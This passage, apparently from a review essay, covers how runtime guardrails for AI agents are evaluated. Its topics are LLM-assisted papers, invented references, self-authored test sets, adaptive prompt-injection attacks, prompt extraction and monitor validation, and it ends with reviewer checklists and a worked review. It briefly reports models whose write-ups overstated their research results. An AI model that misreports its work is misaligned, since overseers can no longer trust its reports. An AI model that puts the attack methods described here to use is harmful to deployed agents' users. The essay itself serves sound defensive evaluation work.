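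The best argument against relying on real traffic is that it contains few serious accidents, and people don't notice all of them. A year of real traffic might include none of the five hazards that the predicate guard missed, while a tester who thought of them could expose the gap in an afternoon. Real traffic is therefore good for estimating how often known accidents happen, but hard test cases are better for finding accidents that nobody has seen yet.

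Old traffic may also predict poorly when the agent changes. OpenAI's simulation was more accurate than assuming each behavior would stay at its previous rate, but mainly where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all behaviors, the results were mixed. If the agent rarely changes, last month's accident rate may predict a guardrail's protection as well as any test. After the agent gets a new model or tool, the developer needs to replay recent tasks with the new version and run the guardrail in shadow mode before relying on the old rate.

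## How LLM-assisted writing affects this literature

Most people who judge a runtime safety mechanism rely almost entirely on the paper, which an LLM may well have helped to write. This doesn't affect the evidence if the LLM only corrected the English, but it can determine the result if the LLM wrote the attack cases used to test the mechanism.

### How many papers show signs of LLM help

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, started from 379 words that LLMs tend to overuse. They projected how often authors would have used each word without LLMs, based on papers from 2018 to 2022, and compared this with actual use. The word "these," for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a projected 33%. They then calculated a minimum for the share of papers with LLM help:

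share with LLM help ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

Here q is the observed share of papers containing the word and h is the projected share. For "these," the minimum share of LLM-assisted papers is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The true share is higher if some LLM-assisted papers don't contain the word, so the researchers combined many words to get closer to it. They estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of LLM help by the end of 2025.

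That figure counts any help anywhere in a paper, including light editing. In passages of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, although some may have picked up words from LLMs. Simpler counts give much lower figures. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) puts the share at more than 10% of all papers published in 2024, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52% for biomedical papers that year.

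Estimates for computer science are older and disagree widely. Two studies of the same abstracts from early 2024 estimated LLM use at 18% and 35%, a gap that Holzwarth and colleagues attribute to the prompts and models each study used to imitate LLM text. The thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analyzed 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and found the largest and fastest growth in computer science. LLM use was also higher in short papers, in crowded research areas and among first authors who post preprints often. Research on agent guardrails is crowded, but none of these estimates is specific to AI safety or computer security.

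### More papers, and prose that reveals less

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared authors' output before and after their first abstract with signs of LLM help. On the preprint server arXiv, these authors produced 36% more papers than similar authors who hadn't adopted LLMs. The researchers left out core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't inflate the result. They can't show that LLMs caused the increase, since people may start using an LLM when they have more to write up. Their data end in June 2024, before agents could do much of the research themselves.

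Polished prose used to be weak evidence that authors had taken care, but it no longer is. The same study found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of LLM help, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, followed the same pattern.

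The size of a test set may be losing its value in a similar way. A thousand labeled scenarios once took someone weeks to write, but an LLM can now write them in an afternoon. Kusumegi and colleagues measured only writing, so extending their finding to test sets is an inference.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Since October 1, 2026, it has allowed each submitter two new papers a month and no more than three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper kept most people's output low, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only a few. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope," and reports that it also sees more cases of authors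 splitting one study into several papers.

Submissions to the preprint server kept rising in the first month of its author cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have slowed the growth, but one month of data isn't enough to tell.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many of the low-quality papers. A limit per person addresses that problem but has no effect on someone who posts one weak paper. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science on arXiv now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though AI tools let researchers get from a question to a result much faster. The limit could be a particular problem for research on guardrails, which needs many more narrow papers that each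 retest one published mechanism. An author allowed only two submissions a month may prefer to use them for new proposals.

### Invented references

References to papers that don't exist are among the easiest signs of unchecked LLM output to count. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers to citation databases. A few references failed to match even before LLMs became common, often because of unusual formatting, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. By August 2025, that increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv. For all of 2025, they estimate about 147,000 invented references across the four collections.

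Invented references are spread thinly over many papers whose other references are mostly real. Moderators and reviewers remove few of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references in arXiv submissions get past moderation, which isn't designed to check reference lists. When they traced invented references from biology preprints to the published versions, 85.3% were still there. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a year's suspension if their submissions contain clear evidence of unchecked LLM output, such as invented references.

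In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 2.2 million references in papers from four AI conferences and four security conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found at least one invalid reference in 1.01% of the security papers and 1.08% of the AI papers. The highest rate was 2.56%, at the security conference NDSS, but that represents only 18 papers. Across all eight conferences, the rate rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. The timing points to LLMs, though Xu and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause. People also copy one another's mistakes, and one wrong title appeared in 16 papers.

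Research on language processing shows a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three major conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

Such counts are easy to inflate. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references, but a manual check found only 739 to be invalid. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports an even larger error and withdraws its own earlier estimate that 17% of references in AI survey papers couldn't be resolved. Faulty text extraction from PDF files had made real references look invented.

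An invented reference shows that nobody checked that reference. The paper's experiment may still be right, but there is good reason to check any results the paper copies from other work. Comparisons between guardrails often rely on copied results, as the firewall study's comparison with CaMeL did.

### A complete paper without an opponent

Suppose an author asks an LLM for a guardrail to protect agents that manage cloud storage. The LLM writes 40 rules, 600 labeled scenarios, the code to run them and the paper. The guardrail scores 97%. The author publishes everything, and anyone who runs the code gets the same score. Nothing in the paper is fabricated, but nobody has tried to defeat the guardrail or used it for real work. The score mostly measures how well the LLM's rules agree with its own labels, and a danger that the LLM doesn't recognize will be missing from both.

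Researchers can produce the same gap without an LLM, and several of the proposals described earlier rest on tests that their own authors wrote and scored. An LLM makes such papers much easier to produce and harder to recognize, because 600 varied scenarios look more thorough than 14 scripted checks.

Synthetic traces with LLM labels are the most exposed to this problem. A public benchmark is safer because other people wrote its tasks, although an author can have an LLM adjust the guardrail until its score improves. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, but an LLM may have left the route an attacker would use out of the formal model. Human red-teaming and field deployment need people other than the author and the LLM. An author could have an LLM invent an account of either, but that would be fraud, whereas an author could produce the cloud storage paper just by being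 inattentive.

Authors can also have LLMs do the research itself, in which case the write-up needs checking as much as the test does. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, though they had already been exposed to the human method. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results.

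Neither study tested safety mechanisms, and both are too small to give a general failure rate. But each had a check that a guardrail preprint may lack. Epoch AI could compare the models' claims with a known human result, and Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had already worked on the questions. A new guardrail against a new threat has no earlier result for comparison, and its author may be the only person who has thought about the problem for long.

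Peer reviewers could do this check if they had time. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers didn't check references thoroughly, and checking whether a test set omits an important attack takes far longer. Some reviewers may give the job to an LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that reviewing agents could verify claims and flag inconsistent methods, but are unsure whether this would help. An LLM can easily detect that an abstract claims more than the tables support. It is less likely to detect a missing attack if it tends to miss the same attacks as the LLM that wrote the test, and a second approving review from a similar model would add little.

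### A summary checked against its source

Errors can also enter when someone summarizes a test. In August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a note summarizing Anthropic's post on auto mode. The note is labeled as AI-assisted, and two statements in it don't match the post.

Anthropic describes Apollo Research's test attacks as synthetic and "more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted," and warns readers not to treat the resulting 7% miss rate as the rate on real traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance's note attaches a remark about these attacks to another team's test. Its readers might therefore wrongly discount that team's result and accept Apollo's without the caveat.

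The note also omits that a percentage covers only flagged sessions. Without that limit, Anthropic's 6.3% for manual approval would mean that about one in 16 of all manual sessions did serious harm, which the post gives no reason to believe.

Anthropic added an update to the post in October, so the August wording may have differed slightly. One note isn't enough to show how often AI-assisted summaries contain such errors, or that AI caused these two. People make the same mistakes, as the mismatched attack success rates in the firewall study show. A reader can find this kind of error only by opening the source, whoever wrote the summary, because the misplaced remark and the bare percentage both look reasonable on their own.

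### What LLMs make easier

People who write in a second language probably benefit most. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM help in 72% of 2025 biomedical papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. The increase in output that Kusumegi and colleagues found on arXiv was 43% for authors with Asian names, and 24% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. A reviewer who marks papers down for sounding like an LLM would therefore penalize second-language writers far more often than others, without learning anything about the guardrail.

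LLMs should also make it cheaper to retest other people's mechanisms. Public benchmarks are cheap to run, so much of the cost of a retest is the labor of getting someone else's code to work, and coding agents can do a lot of that. The results of Kirgis and colleagues suggest that people should still interpret the retest.

An LLM can also act as the attacker that the cloud storage paper lacked, as AutoDojo's did against ten defenses. An author who has an LLM write 600 scenarios would learn more by having it spend the same effort attacking the guardrail. If an attack succeeds, ordinary code can confirm the damage in the simulated environment, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the attack. A failed attack is harder to interpret, especially if the same model wrote the guardrail and misses the same weaknesses when attacking it.

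### Disclosure rules or the evidence alone

arXiv permits authors to use AI if they disclose it. Gray finds that authors still conceal or play down their use of LLMs and argues for more comprehensive disclosure requirements. A paper on verifying LLM computations, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), has the kind of statement such a rule might produce. The authors write that they used LLMs for light editing, and not to design attacks, build systems or analyze results.

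One objection is that disclosure rules mainly burden honest authors. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that software claiming to detect LLM text is often inaccurate, so an author who conceals LLM use is unlikely to be caught. If nine in ten papers have had some LLM help, a general statement that an LLM was used does little to distinguish between them. Reviewers could instead ignore how a paper was written and judge only its evidence.

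Readers can check some evidence for themselves, such as a machine-checked proof or a successful attack that anyone can repeat. Test cases and labels are harder to judge. For example, two sets of 600 scenarios may look equally good, even if the LLM that wrote the guardrail also wrote one set and engineers who had never seen the guardrail wrote the other. The engineers' set is a much stronger test, but readers can't tell from the files which set that is.

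Authors should disclose which model wrote the attacks and the labels, which model judged the results, and how much of this work people checked. Disclosing help with the prose matters much less. A rule that treats both kinds of help alike may backfire, because authors who expect to be penalized for disclosing LLM-edited prose have a reason to leave the whole statement blank.

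## What reviewers should demand

Researchers and government agencies have published a good deal of advice on testing defenses and AI systems, though little of it is binding. Most of the advice concerns models or benchmarks rather than runtime mechanisms, but nearly all of it applies to runtime mechanisms too.

### Advice from researchers

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for people defending image classifiers, when other researchers were quickly breaking most published defenses. They ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals and capabilities and assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defense may rely on a secret only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A guardrail's hidden prompt may fail the second condition, since attackers can sometimes get a model to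 repeat its prompt.

Several checks test the attack rather than the defense. An attack should succeed against an undefended model, and it should succeed more often with a larger budget. In the adaptive test of Progent, for example, the useful check would be to measure how often the disguised attack succeeds against an agent with no defense.

Carlini and colleagues included each item on their list because it would have exposed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. They call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it blindly. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows why. Its appendix goes through the list item by item, but the entry under "threat model" mostly describes the defense, such as its lack of an attack detector, and omits what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The appendix is still helpful because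 it lets a reviewer spot the omission quickly.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three, fully or partly. Inappropriate threat models and laboratory-only testing each appeared in more than half of the papers.

In a common source of Android apps, most harmless apps come from Google Play, while much of the malware comes from Chinese app stores. In one experiment, a malware detector had a recall of 96.4% on such a mix, but 84.6% when both kinds of app came from Google Play. Google Play's web address was among the five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognize the store. A guardrail trained on generated traces could similarly learn to recognize style if the LLM writes safe and unsafe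 traces slightly differently. The detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

In one experiment, a simple linear classifier outperformed a neural network at finding software vulnerabilities on the network's own dataset. Without that comparison, readers might have attributed the network's score to its complexity.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) similarly reviewed 72 papers on LLMs and security from 2023 and 2024. All 72 had at least one of nine mistakes. The most common, failing to identify the exact model, affected 53 papers throughout, and none of them acknowledged it. To test how much this matters, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a hate speech detector whose paper had specified only "GPT-4." Its recall was 82% with one version of GPT-4 and 41% with another. A guardrail that runs on a hosted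 LLM could change just as much after an update.

### Government guidance and conference rules

The closest official guidance is UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. It covers safeguards against misuse and recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties either collect some of it or assess it.
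4. Plan regular retests.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the AI center at the US standards agency NIST, describes how American and British red-teamers developed injection attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, then tried them on held-out tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. Testing on held-out tasks showed that the attack hadn't merely been fitted to a few examples, so authors who attack their own mechanism should also test their attacks on held-out tasks.

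CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. It suggests reporting results for each goal separately, because leaking a user's files does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

Newer documents are narrower or unfinished. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers benchmarks for models and agents, but NIST's list of AI news showed no final version in early December. A best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agent evaluations and red-teaming of safeguards, the two topics a reviewer of runtime mechanisms needs most. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft open for comment until December 18, offers common terms that authors could use in their threat models to describe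 the goals, capabilities and knowledge of people who attack agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends that they have both people and AI systems attack their control measures before deployment, and that they validate their monitors.

Researchers don't have to follow any of this guidance when they write a paper. The US practices are voluntary, as is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which isn't designed for academics who build systems only for research. Conferences can set binding rules, but they revise them every year. In 2025, the machine learning conference NeurIPS rejected papers submitted without its checklist, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they explained why. USENIX Security expected authors to share code and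 data by default and to justify any exception.

Such rules mostly require authors to disclose what they did. They don't require a particular experiment, so authors can comply without testing an adaptive attack. Baek and colleagues point out that sharing code doesn't establish that it is complete, that it runs or that anyone has reproduced the result. Some conferences therefore have a separate committee run the code, which is called artifact evaluation.

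### Demands that depend on the claim

Reviewers should demand evidence that matches the paper's claim. The last column of the table gives a substitute for authors who lack the resources to provide the full evidence.

| Claim | Demand | Reason | Acceptable substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects these cases | Held-out set | Designers overlook the same dangers in the rules and in the tests | Cases by colleagues who haven't seen the rules |
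| Detects these cases | False positives on ordinary work | Invented harmless cases may be too easy | The harmless tasks in a public benchmark |
| Detects these cases | Simple baseline | The test itself may be easy | A word-count classifier and a general-purpose LLM with a short prompt |
| Resists attackers | Threat model | Without one, no result can contradict the claim | None, since it costs only the writing |
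| Resists attackers | Adaptive attacks with a reported budget | A real attacker can see a refusal and try again | An LLM attacker with a small budget |
| Resists attackers | Attackers other than the authors | Authors have a reason to stop early | Human-written attacks from a past competition |
| Reduces harm in use | Live traffic | Test cases have the wrong mix of requests | None, so the authors should make a narrower claim |
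| Reduces harm in use | Comparison group | Incidents rise and fall for other reasons | A gradual rollout to teams in random order |
| Reduces harm in use | Account of how misses were found | A mechanism's log contains only its own verdicts | Human review of a random sample of allowed actions |

A held-out set loses its value if researchers use it to choose the guardrail's threshold. Arp and colleagues recommend setting test data aside at the start and tuning on a separate set. They also warn against removing cases with uncertain labels from the test, because ambiguous actions will also occur in deployment. Authors can report results with and without those cases.

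For adaptive attacks, success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts are more useful than a single rate. If the rate is still rising at 100 attempts, the test stopped too early to show how much the mechanism can withstand. Replayed competition attacks are a weaker substitute because they don't adapt to the mechanism being tested.

Papers about harm in use also need to define harm the same way for both groups. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's policies or security measures. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. Near misses are presumably more common than incidents, so counting them separately could make a smaller trial informative. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed them, so a paper on both accidents and attacks would need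 a second count.

### Demands for every paper

Some information is necessary whatever the claim.

| Demand | Reason | Acceptable substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A mechanism can't block an action it never examines | A list of the routes it doesn't check |
| Utility cost | Blocking every action would stop every attack | Benign utility on one public benchmark |
| Confidence intervals | The result may come from a few cases or many near-copies | Raw counts, with the number of independent scenarios |
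| Exact versions | An update can change the result | The date of the test and the fullest model name available |
| Validation of LLM judges | The judge's errors may be larger than the effect | Human labels for a random sample, made without seeing the judge's |
| Disclosure of interests | Authors may profit from a good result | None, since it costs nothing |
| Runnable code | Others need it to repeat the test or try new attacks | Confidential access for reviewers |

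Runnable code may be the most valuable of these demands. Carlini and colleagues report that one team examining the defenses from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. Working code would have let the team spend most of that time on attacks. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a one-line command that runs the whole defense on a given input. For a guardrail, that command would take a proposed action and its context and return a verdict.

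The version of the agent's model matters as well as the guardrail's. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one and 16.1% on the other. If researchers tested their guardrail with the first version and the undefended agent with the second, the guardrail would appear to cut successful attacks by about 70% even if it did nothing.

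### A worked review

Suppose a submission presents a guardrail that "protects deployed office agents from prompt injection in real time." The test traces came from an LLM, which wrote 50 outlines and turned each into five unsafe traces and five safe ones. The guardrail, which runs on another model from the same family, read each trace only after it was complete. It flagged 245 of the 250 unsafe traces and 20 of the 250 safe ones. The abstract reports only "98% detection."

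The evidence concerns detection, but the abstract claims that the guardrail protects deployed agents from attackers. A reviewer could ask the following questions:

- Who checked the labels, given that the guardrail's model and the one that wrote the traces belong to the same family?
- Did you change the guardrail after seeing its mistakes on these traces?
- How well does a classifier do if it only counts words? A high score would suggest that the unsafe traces differ in style.
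- How many outlines do the five misses come from?
- How often does the guardrail flag real office work? It flagged 8% of the safe traces. If one real trace in 100 were unsafe, only about 11% of its alarms would be correct.
- Does the guardrail raise the alarm before the harmful action or after it? Reading a finished trace can't show that it works in real time.
- What does the attacker know about the guardrail, and how many attempts do they get?
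- Which actions can the agent take without the guardrail seeing them?
- Which model versions did you use, where is the code, and do you sell the guardrail?

Suppose the authors reply that they revised the guardrail's prompt twice after reading its mistakes, that nobody checked the labels, and that the word-count classifier caught 90% of the unsafe traces at the same false positive rate. All five misses came from one outline.

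The first answer means that the 98% doesn't measure performance on unseen cases. The third suggests that most of the test was easy and that the guardrail contributed the eight points between 90% and 98%. With 250 independent traces, the 95% interval for detection would be about 95% to 99%. But if the traces from each outline succeed or fail together, the guardrail caught 49 of 50 outlines, and the interval is about 90% to nearly 100%. Neither interval corrects for the tuning or the labels.

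The evidence supports a much narrower claim: "On 500 LLM-generated traces that we also used for tuning, the guardrail flagged 98% of those labeled unsafe and 8% of those labeled safe. A word-count classifier flagged 90% of the unsafe traces at the same false positive rate. We did not test unseen traces, live agents or adaptive attacks." The title and abstract need the same limits, since many readers won't read the rest of the paper.

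Three tests would improve the paper without a company's help. The first is to freeze the guardrail and run it on new traces written by colleagues, half of them based on harmless office work. The second is to run it on AgentDojo, which would show whether it acts in time and how many ordinary tasks it disrupts. The third is to give an LLM attacker 20 attempts per case, which would provide some evidence about resistance. If the guardrail still did well, the paper could reasonably claim that it detects injections it hasn't seen and withstands a weak adaptive attacker, but the claim about deployed agents would still need evidence from a deployment.

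### Small groups can't pay for everything

The objection about cost is convincing for live traffic, which only an agent's operator has. If reviewers required results from live traffic in every paper, they would limit the field to large companies, whose data outsiders often can't check. Human red-teaming is also expensive.

Other demands are much easier to meet, since public benchmarks take few resources to run and an LLM can act as the attacker. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo, then published the result for others to use. CAISI acknowledged when announcing its draft on benchmarks that benchmarks can't meet every objective, but said they may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources.

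A small group that uses an LLM as its attacker should run it in a sealed test environment. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI red-teamers only where actions outside the task couldn't harm critical systems.

Authors who can't afford a test can still narrow their claims. When Arp and colleagues counted mistakes in papers, they did not count a problem if the paper had limited its claims to allow for it. But narrower claims could get a paper rejected if reviewers prefer bold ones, so reviewers must be willing to accept a modest paper with good evidence over an ambitious one without it.

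### Publishing attacks may help attackers

An author who breaks a widely used guardrail may have good reason not to publish the exact text of the attack. But if nobody else can see it, readers have to trust the reported success rate. This is especially a problem when the attack failed, because readers can't tell whether the author tried hard enough.

Reviewers can ask to see the attack text in confidence, while the published paper gives only the attack's class, budget and results. UK AISI similarly suggests that companies share their full justification with relevant third parties and publish a version that may be redacted. Once the vendor of a deployed system has fixed the weakness, the author can release the rest. Withholding attacks on a research prototype that nobody uses protects no one, so reviewers should normally expect those attacks to be public.

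The objection is weaker when authors use it to withhold the guardrail itself, since attackers may learn how the guardrail works anyway. If a guardrail works only while its rules are hidden, the paper should include evidence that attackers can't infer those rules from its refusals.

### Early ideas need room

A new design may be valuable before anyone has tested it thoroughly. Carlini and colleagues note that some of the strongest defenses in 2019 didn't meet every item on their checklist. CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted data would have been worth publishing even without a benchmark score, since other researchers could examine the argument and build on it. Reviewers who demanded a field trial of every new design would delay such work for little benefit.

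An early paper can claim only that the design is possible and works on a few examples. It still needs a threat model and a list of what it didn't test, which take little effort to write. Later papers may cite the idea as though it had been shown to work. Carlini and Wagner had this problem with a 2017 study of attackers who don't know that a defense exists. They considered such attackers only to show that some defenses failed even against them. They later regretted not making this explicit and asked others to stop citing the study to justify such a weak test. A clear statement in the abstract of what the paper has shown won't prevent every misreading, but later reviewers can cite it to correct one.

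### Reviewers have little time

A reviewer with several papers to read can't rerun experiments or search for missing attacks. Long checklists may not help much, since even prepared reviewers disagree. Evertz and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for their 15 reviewers and tested them on a few papers first, but average agreement beyond chance between two reviewers was still only 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Arp and colleagues reached 0.83 on a similar measure, but they had six experienced reviewers who met regularly and twice went back over completed reviews after changing the criteria. Few conferences could organize that for every submission.

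Authors should make their evidence easy to check, for example with a one-page table that lists each claim, the test that supports it, the number of independent cases and the page with the result. A reviewer can then check two or three entries instead of searching the whole paper. Reviewers should ask for numbers where possible, because they can agree more easily on whether a number is present than on whether a threat model is "appropriate."

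A reviewer with only 20 minutes should first look for the false positive rate on ordinary work and the number of attempts the attacker had. Readers can't tell whether the mechanism is usable without the false positive rate, and a paper that omits the number of attempts shouldn't claim to resist attackers. These two checks would have been enough to send the invented submission's abstract back for revision.
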